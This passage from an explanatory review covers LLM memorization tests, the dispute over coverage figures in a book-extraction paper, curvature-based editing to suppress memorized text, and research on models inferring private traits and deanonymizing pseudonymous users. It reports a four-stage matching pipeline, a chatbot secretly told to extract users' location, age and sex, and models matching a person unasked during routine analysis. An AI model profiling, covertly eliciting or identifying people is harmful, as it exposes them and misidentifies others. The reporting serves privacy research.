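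This test can also disagree with the counterfactual one, because the ratio detects common text but can miss text that is predictable from the prompt. Suppose Marta's letter gives her phone number at the top and again at the bottom. After a prefix that includes the first mention, any good model can easily predict the second, but the number remains very unlikely after random text. The ratio would therefore be very large, and the test would indicate memorization when the model had only copied from the prompt. A model trained without the letter would do equally well, so the counterfactual score would be close to zero.

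### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

All three problems (short matches, predictable text and prompts that give away the answer) come up in a 2026 dispute. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) set out to show that fine-tuning can undo the protections that stop chatbots from reciting books. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original prose, and tested them on summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data contained only Haruki Murakami's books, and the test books were by 32 other authors.

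They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, and that the longest unbroken passages exceeded 460 words. These two results come from different measurements. The percentage is a book's *coverage*, the share of its words that at least one output matched. To calculate it, they generated 100 outputs for each excerpt and compared every output with the whole book. They counted any run of five or more matching words, after trimming five-word runs that also appeared in the summary.

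In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of this measure. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text, but objects to the coverage figures. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" is too ordinary to show that a model memorized a particular novel, and the procedure gives the model many chances to produce it. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. A single match then counts as covering every place in the book where the phrase occurs. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the original paper reported coverage between 20% and 51%, although no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its own excerpt.

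The summaries make this worse. They are about half as long as the excerpts and follow the same order, so they supply many of the names, events and distinctive words. Cooper invents an example in which a summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh. If the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book happens to contain those eight words, they count as memorized. The trimming step removes none of them, because no five appear in a row in the summary.

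Cooper proposes the comparison described above, which is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained and measure the coverage. The paper did not do this. It did test models fine-tuned on synthetic stories instead of real books, and described the result as near-zero extraction. But GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that test was 19.4%, and Cooper argues that the same measure cannot be read as almost no extraction there and as extraction of a fifth of a book elsewhere.

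The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not name the critique, but it contains checks that bear on it. These are its average coverage figures:

| Comparison | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| A book and an unrelated book | 0.90% |
| A book and GPT-4o's outputs from its summaries, before fine-tuning | 7.36% |
| A book and a fine-tuned model's outputs for an unrelated book | 11.10% |
| A book and the outputs of models fine-tuned on the same author | 35.24% |
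| A book and the outputs of models fine-tuned on Murakami | 48.54% |

The third row suggests that common phrases alone can produce about 11 percentage points of coverage, nearly a third of the average for models fine-tuned on the same author. It does not measure how much of the text the summaries reveal, because its summaries describe a different book. The second row uses the right summaries, but with a model that had not yet been trained to turn them into novel-like prose. The researchers also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary overlapped with its excerpt and the length of the longest match. This supports memorization as the explanation for the long matches, which Cooper does not dispute, more than for the thousands of short ones.

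Phrases that matched by chance therefore probably don't explain most of the average coverage. But these checks can't establish how much of it is memorization, so the 85–90% figure is not a reliable measure of how much of a book a model has stored. The unbroken passages of hundreds of words are much better evidence, enough to show that the models had memorized parts of the books.

Cooper also rejects the paper's suggestion that the outputs could replace the originals. The matching fragments are scattered among other text, and a reader would need the book to pick them out and put them in order. They would also need it to write the summaries. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 per book.

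### What each kind of error costs

The coverage figures spread quickly. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quoted the paper's claim that models reproduced over 80% of a book's verbatim content, and Cooper wrote the critique after prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper in court. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the court in GEMA's case against OpenAI relied heavily on computer science findings.

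In a copyright case, a false claim of memorization could lead to a developer losing its model. If judges decide that a model contains a copy of a book, plaintiffs could seek the destruction of infringing copies, according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, told the magazine that he isn't sure whether "contains" is accurate. A false claim could also hurt an author, who might build a lawsuit on evidence that is discredited under questioning. If a test misses real memorization, as exact matching does when a model changes a few words, an author with a good claim may have no evidence to give the court.

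In a privacy case, mistaking inference for memorization leads to the wrong repair. If a model gives Marta's diagnosis and an investigator wrongly concludes that it memorized her letter, the developer may remove the letter and retrain, only for the model to infer the diagnosis again from other pages. Tiwari and colleagues make a similar point about common text, arguing that removing particular records will largely fail when the output comes from a widespread pattern. Mistaking memorization for inference leaves the stored record in the model. A hospital that releases a model after this mistake may expose its patients, and it can't take back what users have already extracted.

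Memorization researchers would generally rather miss real cases than report false ones. That is a sensible rule for a scientific claim or for evidence in court, but a poor one for the hospital, where a false alarm may only cause a delay. The hospital therefore has good reason to investigate records that would fall well short of proof in court.

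## Whether memorization and reasoning use different parts of a model

Comparing a model's output with its training data can show that the model memorized Marta's letter, but not where in the weights the letter is stored. To remove the letter and keep the model useful, a developer needs recitation and reasoning to depend on at least partly different weights. Otherwise, an edit that stops the recitation will also damage the reasoning.

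A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and memorization and reasoning may happen in different ones. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) summarizes research that places stored facts in the lower and middle layers and multi-step reasoning in the upper ones. Researchers have changed single facts by editing middle layers, which supports the claim about where facts are stored. But each layer contributes to many tasks, so switching one off is an imprecise way to remove a fact or skill. More recent work looks for a boundary between memorization and reasoning within the layers.

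### The curvature of the loss

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find out whether memorization and reasoning use different parts of a model. The paper, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, separates the two using the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next.

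Suppose we change a trained model's weights slightly, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. Each set of proportions is a *direction*. A small change of size ε increases the loss by roughly ½cε², where c is the *curvature* in that direction. The loss rises steeply in directions where c is large (a sharp curve) and hardly changes where c is small (a flat one).

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized passage curves sharply as the model's weights change. Reciting a passage exactly depends on precise weights, so a small change to them can break it. Predicting text from general patterns is less sensitive to such changes.

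Averaging over many passages reverses this. A direction that matters only for reciting Marta's letter might have a curvature of 100 on the letter and 0 on 999 other passages, which averages to 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar everywhere might have a curvature of 1 on every passage, which averages to 1. The direction that was sharpest for the letter is then ten times flatter than the one for grammar. In an average over a large data set, flat directions are therefore those that few texts use, and memorized text should depend on them heavily.

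### Removing the flat components

Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a model with billions of weights, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They applied it to individual *weight matrices*, the tables of numbers inside each layer:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each matrix W, they recorded the signals going in and the *gradients* coming back, which measure how the loss would change if the matrix's output changed.
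2. They found the main directions among the incoming signals, v₁, v₂ and so on, and among the gradients, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each direction has a number for its strength: μⱼ for vⱼ and λᵢ for uᵢ.
3. They rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, each pairing one output direction with one input direction: W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ. The approximate curvature of a component is λᵢ × μⱼ.
4. They ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones until these made up 60% of the total, set the rest to zero and put the matrix back together.

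They tested the edit on the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, changing two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. The procedure doesn't require a list of texts to forget, but they used some known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose the edit's settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses a list of passages to find weights to switch off, did nearly as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. The edit's success on texts that nobody had singled out is good evidence that memorized texts have something in common in the weights.

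It is weaker evidence that curvature is the only way to find it. A simpler edit, which ranked a matrix's components by size and ignored the gradients, brought the two rates down to 3.0% and 17.5%. On a version of OLMo-2 with 1 billion weights, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations, with a rate of 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. *Perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84. The memorized text may still be in the model. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the average run of correctly recited tokens doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3. They don't claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect some to resurface after further training.

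### Facts and arithmetic fall in between

The same edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from the weights alone (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The difference is clearest on trivia questions. Editing the model lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% when it had to rely on its weights, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still read and use a fact, but it had more trouble producing one unaided.

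Facts are a mixed case because they are specific but don't depend on any one wording. Many texts may mention that Paris is the capital of France, so the weights behind that fact affect many predictions, while those behind the name of a small company's chief executive affect very few. After the edit, accuracy barely changed on the most common kinds of fact but fell by 78% on which person runs which company.

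The damage to arithmetic is more surprising, since a model can add numbers it has never seen together. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out every step correctly and reached 20 + 80 + 160, as the original had, but then gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, compares this to how people rely on multiplication tables. But Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause. Calculation may use memorized sums, or it may use a precise mechanism that few other tasks need. Either would have low curvature in the average, so low curvature suggests narrow use but doesn't prove memorization.

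The ranges in the table also cover only a selection of tests. In the full results, the score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell to 40% of its original value. Some of the reasoning scores were low from the start. On one puzzle with three possible answers, the original model got 34.8% right, about the rate expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Two tests with higher original scores are more informative. Accuracy stayed at about 82% on a puzzle about who is lying, and rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on a test of evaluating true-or-false expressions.

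The study did not test hazardous tasks, but a dangerous technical project would typically require obscure facts, exact calculation and planning. If the pattern holds, an edit of this kind would weaken the first two and leave planning largely intact. The model would give less reliable help on its own, but a user who gave it the right document and a calculator would recover much of what the edit removed. The edit would also make the model less reliable for chemists and engineers who need the same facts and calculations for legitimate work.

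### Follow-up work and rival methods

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently tested the idea on much smaller networks, where they could calculate the curvature of each layer exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, the classifier recognized the photographs almost as well as before but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained on.

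The method failed in the last layer, because accuracy on photographs and on noise rose and fell together. The result also depended on which data the researchers used to measure curvature. They warn that the pattern may change in larger models, especially where the memorized content has meaning or is spread over many examples. The method also suppresses memorized material in bulk, so a developer could not use it to delete Marta's letter and keep a famous speech.

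Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, instead target one passage at a time. Their method finds a few *neurons*, the small units within a layer, that make the model more likely to produce the next word of a known passage, and changes what those neurons contribute. They tested it on 634 passages that an earlier OLMo model could reproduce. After at most five such changes per passage, 24.45% were still recoverable, compared with 32.02% for the closest earlier method. The developer must already know the passage to use the method. The researchers describe the result as suppression and don't claim that the information is gone.

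Facts are harder to target than passages because a model can store one fact in several places. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for the parts of a model needed to answer a question in one format, such as open-ended or multiple-choice. In tests on countries' official languages, switching these parts off cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in that format, but by at most 8% in any other. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it recovered most of the lost accuracy, partly by using the parts that serve other formats. An edit that stops a model from answering "What is Marta's diagnosis?" may therefore not stop it from confirming the diagnosis when someone suggests it.

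The strongest evidence against a clean separation comes from *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models on four-digit addition and made 5% of the answers wrong, for example 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to give the correct answer, 5485, even for these sums, and memorized the wrong ones only later. After that, they still worked out the correct answer partway through their layers and replaced it with the wrong one near the end. A second task involved chains of relationships between people. Erasing the intermediate person from a model's calculations harmed its memory of wrong answers too, although it could in principle have stored those without any intermediate step.

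Memorization in these models clearly used the parts involved in reasoning, but that does not mean reasoning needs memorization. Du and colleagues found that the parts involved in reasoning were roughly a subset of those involved in memorization, so a developer could remove the parts used only for memorization and keep the rest. Merullo and colleagues saw something similar when they edited an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. Its accuracy in giving the true labels of the mislabeled images rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, as if the correct answers had already been available in the model.

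### What reasoning draws on in the training data

Another way to compare facts and reasoning is to trace each answer back to the documents that made it more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They estimated mathematically what removing each document would do, instead of retraining the models without it. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

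For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger, even though answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a method. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, for example, its top 100 documents always included some that explained how, in code or in formulas. Documents that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, while the influential documents for each factual question were largely different.

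So deleting a few documents might remove a fact but probably not a skill. However, the researchers examined only a sample of 5 million training documents, and they acknowledge that they could have missed rarer, more influential ones. They also tested only simple mathematics. Their result can be reconciled with the sheep problem, because a model may learn from many documents how to set out a calculation and still rely on narrow, fragile parts of its weights to get the sum right.

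### Whether a model could reason well without memorizing

Even if developers could separate memorization and reasoning, doing so might make the model less accurate. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that accurate learning can require memorization when the data have a *long tail*, meaning a few common kinds of case and many rare ones.

A program learning to classify birds from n photographs may see a species only once. Memorizing that species' label will help with future photographs if the species makes up about one in n of all birds, but it is useless if the species is so rare that it will never appear again. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the program can avoid missing useful labels only by memorizing useless ones too.

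Feldman considers a hypothetical dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common classes.

The argument helps explain why a model stores Marta's phone number along with rare facts that somebody will want. It also predicts that limiting memorization will damage rare cases most, as the curvature edit did with company bosses. But Feldman's result concerns labels rather than long passages, so it does not show that a good model has to reproduce letters or novels. A model can benefit from learning a fact on one obscure page without being able to recite the page.

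Rare items can also become useful in combination. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three images, some showing symbols that appeared only once in training. Networks that memorized those symbols and processed each image separately could correctly add two of them even if they had never seen that pair. Networks prevented from memorizing did much worse. In such cases, the model reasons with items it has memorized. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training. The frontier models that worry safety researchers most may therefore also have learned more of the rare data.

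Some researchers hope to build models that reason well but store few facts, looking them up when needed. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, trained a model with half a billion weights to give correct answers only when the prompt contained the relevant text. Its accuracy on the chosen facts fell from 100% to zero without the text, and it still answered every question with it. However, the test covered only 15 city-country pairs, and the researchers accept that the facts may survive elsewhere in the model. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) starts training on abstract, structured data before the model sees ordinary text, so that it learns to manipulate information before it has many facts to rely on. This improved later training on language, code and mathematics, but the model will still learn facts from the ordinary text that follows.

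## Inferring private facts and identities from ordinary text

Attribute inference, deducing a trait that someone did not state, needs no stored facts about that person. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which someone on a pseudonymous forum complains about an intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand side of the road, and Melbourne is known for them. GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer was in Melbourne.

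This inference required only knowledge of where people make hook turns. Others also require some arithmetic. For example, someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in their first year at school was probably born around 1963.

### Personal traits from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues ran the first comprehensive test of this ability. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled each profile by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. Then they gave the comments to nine models and asked for up to three guesses per attribute.

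GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the label 85.5% of the time. At least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), and its accuracy on location was 86.2%. Within the same family, larger models did better. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers' labels, which they did not check with the Reddit users. Two researchers independently labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, so the labels were at least fairly consistent. The average also includes easy cases. About a quarter of the original labels had the lowest difficulty score, given when a comment more or less stated the answer, as when a student mentions having a master's degree. GPT-4 was generally less accurate on harder cases,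 but it did better on cases where people had to look something up, such as the name of a local drink, than on some that took more reasoning but no outside information. A model that has stored many obscure facts has an advantage at this kind of profiling.

The researchers estimate that GPT-4 did the work about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than a person. They compared one person labelling all the profiles, which took about 112 hours, with one person running a program that handled many profiles at once. GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds per profile, while a person took a few minutes. It would therefore save little time for a stalker with a single target but a lot for someone profiling an entire forum.

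Because the comments were old and public, the models might have trained on them. To check, Staab and colleagues ran a version of the standard extraction test, with 50-token suffixes, on the 720 comments that were at least 100 tokens long. They read every close match and found only widely copied material, including two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a paragraph of law and a meme.

The models had apparently not memorized the comments word for word, but the check for this used greedy decoding, which can miss memorized text, and left out the two Claude models. It also could not detect facts about a user that a model had stored in other words. A model could use such facts only if it recognized whose comments it was reading, which seems unlikely for most of these users but possible.

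An attacker who has no text from a target can try to get some through conversation. In a simulation, the researchers gave a GPT-4 chatbot a friendly public role and a hidden instruction to find out where its users lived, their age and their sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be either more careful or less careful than the simulated users.

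### From traits to names

Traits that reveal little separately can together identify a person. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, estimated in 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender together could single out 87% of Americans. *Deanonymization* means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person or to another account. It used to require either structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator, and this difficulty protected most pseudonymous users.

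Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models remove that protection. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts, removing names, web addresses and account handles but keeping details such as universities, locations and hobbies. The researchers then gave the summary to an *agent* (a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself) with access to web search.

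The agent identified 226 of the 338 people and named the wrong person 25 times. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Its precision was 90%, and its *recall*, the share of true cases found, was 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics, with a precision of 72%, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with a precision of 90%. The researchers suggest that the second group was harder because many of its members wrote about software in general terms and never mentioned an employer or project.

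All these people had made their identities public. For a more realistic case, the researchers used interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. Anthropic had removed identifying details from the interviews before publishing them. From the 125 scientists, the researchers chose 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct.

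That count is uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers. The researchers compared each transcript with the named scientist's public record and rejected two matches because some details conflicted. A wrong person with a similar career could pass the same check. An earlier study found six matches among 24 of the scientists. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also found six in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, but could not tell whether they were the same people because neither group published the names.

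### Four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because researchers can't easily separate what the model contributes from what the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches profiles between two fixed collections, in four stages:

1. *Extract.* A model turns a person's posts into a short profile of details such as jobs, places, interests and habits.
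2. *Search.* Software converts each profile into a list of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks out the candidates closest to the target.
3. *Reason.* A model compares the closest candidates with the target and chooses one or none. A more capable model may then check the choice.
4. *Calibrate.* The system scores how likely each match is to be right. The attacker sets a minimum score and ignores everything below it, so a higher minimum gives fewer matches but more reliable ones.

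In the main test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The researchers compared it with a method adapted from a 2008 attack in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The adapted method compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight.

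| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage helps most when the attacker wants to be almost certain. A high similarity score identifies people who resemble the target, but many engineers in the same city have similar careers, and the score can't show which one is the target. A model can rule out a candidate who graduated in the wrong year. The 45.1% figure may be somewhat high, since the paper's analysis of different pool sizes gives 33.0% at the same precision with the same number of candidates.

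The classical method was designed for film ratings, so the researchers also tried to match the two halves of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions. This was much harder. Their system found 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, while the classical method found none at 99%. At 90% precision, the researchers' system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, compared with 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

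### Larger crowds and more careful users

A real attacker may have to search among millions of accounts. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to results like these:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore lowers the figure by about nine percentage points, which gives roughly 45% for a million candidates. A similar calculation gives about 35% for Reddit accounts, which the researchers had split into an earlier and a later half. Both estimates are rough, because the LinkedIn one extrapolates to a pool about eleven times as large as the largest the researchers tested, and the Reddit one to a pool a hundred times as large.

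The attacker may also search for people who aren't there. In the LinkedIn test, every target had a Hacker News account, but most people don't. Let π be the share of targets who have an account in the pool. Let T be the share of those whom the system matches correctly, and M the share it matches to the wrong account. Let F be the share of people without an account for whom it names one anyway. Then

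precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 50%, and M and F are both 1%. If every target has an account, precision is 98%. If only one in a hundred does, precision falls to 33%, because most matches are then false alarms about people with no account.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that their approach could still find about 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. At that precision, the system could wrongly name an account for only about one in a million of the people without a match. The estimate is fragile because the test included just 5,000 such people and the result depends on the system making no false matches among them, which could easily happen even if its true error rate were hundreds of times too high.

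The test profiles are also biased, because people who link to their LinkedIn page from a forum are not trying to hide and may mention their work more freely than someone who needs a pseudonym. The researchers accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high for ordinary pseudonymous users. They argue that the rate of false matches should still hold, because a well-calibrated system should give no answer more often for careful people rather than make more wrong guesses. This is plausible, but they could not test it on truly anonymous people without exposing them.

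So a careful user who posts rarely is probably much safer than the headline figures suggest. Someone who has written about their job, city and hobbies under the same name for ten years is at much greater risk. They can't easily fix this by being more careful now, because others may already have copies of the old posts.

### Whether the models already knew the answer

Most of the accounts in these tests were public long before developers trained the models, so a model might have identified someone partly from stored facts about them. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data include Reddit and Hacker News, though probably not LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because the system did better when the model spent more effort on reasoning, which should not help much if the model already remembered whose account it was.

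The evidence for this is mixed. On film discussions, more reasoning effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%. In the LinkedIn test, it helped at 99% precision but made no real difference at 90%. Extra reasoning can also help a model use memorized facts, for instance by letting it combine two of them in writing. The gains therefore show that reasoning contributes, as the researchers claim, but they don't show how much memory contributes.

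Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured this more directly by switching off the search tool. They started with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their real identities and linked to pages about their work. For each person, a model wrote an invented interview using some of the facts from those pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The interviews were new, so the models could not have memorized them, but the models could have stored facts about the people.

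The five strongest set-ups all used web search and identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Without search, three recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, identified between 15% and 28%. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified 2.8%.

The order of events also shows where the names came from. In about half of their successful searches, two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, entered the right name before it had appeared in any result. When Wen and Li repeated these cases without search, the models still got about 80% right. In most of the other cases, the models first found the name in the search results, and they got only 25% and 18% of those right without search.

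Memory and search therefore contributed about equally for these two models. But unlike reciting a letter, using this memory required the model to infer a description from the interview, say of a travel writer in Canada, and match it to stored facts about a person. Everyone in the test had also deliberately created a public profile. Memory probably helps less with a private person like Marta, about whom the training data may contain very little.

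A failed attempt to identify someone can hurt someone else. When the right name was in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. If the interview contains something embarrassing or illegal, the person wrongly named may have to explain why it isn't about them.

Lermen and colleagues add that the privacy threat remains even if memorization plays a role, since developers train models on many social media platforms. The threat does remain for the person exposed, but leaving those platforms out of the training data could prevent only the identifications that rely on memorization.

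### Search histories and photographs

Search histories can also reveal people's identities. Ko and colleagues studied histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with the users' names removed. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names and picked 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. An agent used each history to infer the person's likely work, location and habits, then searched the web for someone who matched. The researchers confirmed ten of its identifications from public records.

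The researchers chose search histories with many clues, so ten out of 40 is not a general success rate. But the case shows why linking a name to a history can do so much damage, since every search in it about an illness, a debt or a divorce then reveals something about that person.

The same researchers found that a model may identify someone without being asked. They gave models two small tables of invented customer records, one anonymous and one with customer identifiers. Exactly one person appeared in both. They asked for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who review more products also spend more. Claude 4.5 matched the shared person in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 in 8. An analyst with no interest in anyone's identity could therefore receive a report that identifies a customer. Memorization can't explain the matches because the records were invented.

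Chatbot conversations can also identify their users. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested services that hide users' names from the company running the model. By comparing new conversations with a user's earlier ones, they correctly linked at least one conversation for about 50–75% of users in a collection of programming chats, but for at most about 10% in a collection of general chats. They allowed the method to falsely match 10% of people who were not in its records, an error rate far too high for an attacker searching a large population.

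Photographs can reveal locations in a similar way. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos in California, including selfies and pictures of homes, and asked models where each one was taken. They counted a guess as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres), the limit in California's privacy law. With one guess per photo, GPT-5 was precise 17.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%, compared with 6.0% for people without special training who could search the internet.

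Because the researchers took the photos themselves, the models are unlikely to have stored copies, but they may have stored other pictures of the same streets and learned what Californian houses, plants and road signs generally look like. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2026) tested 525 photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre, for about 17 cents each. Most of these photos came from public collections, so some may have been in the training data. Plants and climate usually helped the model find the right region, while precise answers depended more on small details such as shop signs and street furniture. Cropping out one sign may help, but other details can still reveal the location.

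### When inference is only a statistical guess

A guess about a person can be correct without revealing anything that the person gave away. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raised this objection to earlier research on models trained on tables of records, such as census forms. That research used "attribute inference" in its older sense of filling in a missing field of a training record. Statisticians call this *imputation* and have long done it without any such model, by looking at what is typical of similar people.

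Jayaraman and Evans found that several published attacks did no better than imputation, which guesses missing values from general statistics, and often did worse than always guessing the most common value. These attacks had seemed to show that a model leaked its training records, but the attacker could have made the same guesses without the model.

The result changed when the attacker knew little about the population. In one test, the attacker had to pick out 100 people in Texas hospital data who were likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share of those picks that were right:

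| Records the attacker already had | Imputation without the model | Attack using the model's internal workings |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records could learn the statistics directly and gained almost nothing from the model, but when the attacker had only 50 records, access to the model doubled the success rate. Most of what the model revealed was about the population it was trained on, and the attacker could use this against people whether or not their own records were in the training data. Differential privacy did not prevent this because it limits the influence of individual records.

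Language models give this advantage to everyone who uses them. Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict traits such as income and place of birth from other answers in US census data. Without any examples, it did nearly as well on three of five traits as programs trained on about 100,000 records. An attacker no longer needs to collect statistics about a population, because the model has already learned many of them.

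The objection applies most strongly when there are few possible answers and the model has only general facts about a person. A guess that a nurse is a woman uses nothing that the nurse wrote. A score of 97.8% for guessing sex would also be unremarkable if almost all the users in the sample were men. A fair test would compare the model's score with that of a guess based on the group alone, and credit only the improvement to the person's own text.

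The objection is weaker for the hook turn. Few English speakers live in Melbourne, so a guess based on population statistics would almost always be wrong, and the clue came from the writer's own words. The objection is weakest for deanonymization, because no statistic about software engineers can pick one account out of 89,000. A correct match must depend on details specific to that person.

Even a purely statistical guess can do harm. Suppose Marta writes about tiredness and a change of diet, and an insurer's model predicts that she is probably ill because most people who write about these things are ill. The model has not leaked her record and may have no other information about her, but she could still pay more for insurance, even if she is healthy.

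## Which privacy protections work against extraction and which against inference

A protection built into one model works much better against extraction than against inference. Only models trained on Marta's letter can reproduce it from memory, so their developers can protect her from extraction. But an attacker who wants to infer her diagnosis from her posts can use any capable model, including one without safeguards.

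### Removing duplicates and blocking exact copies

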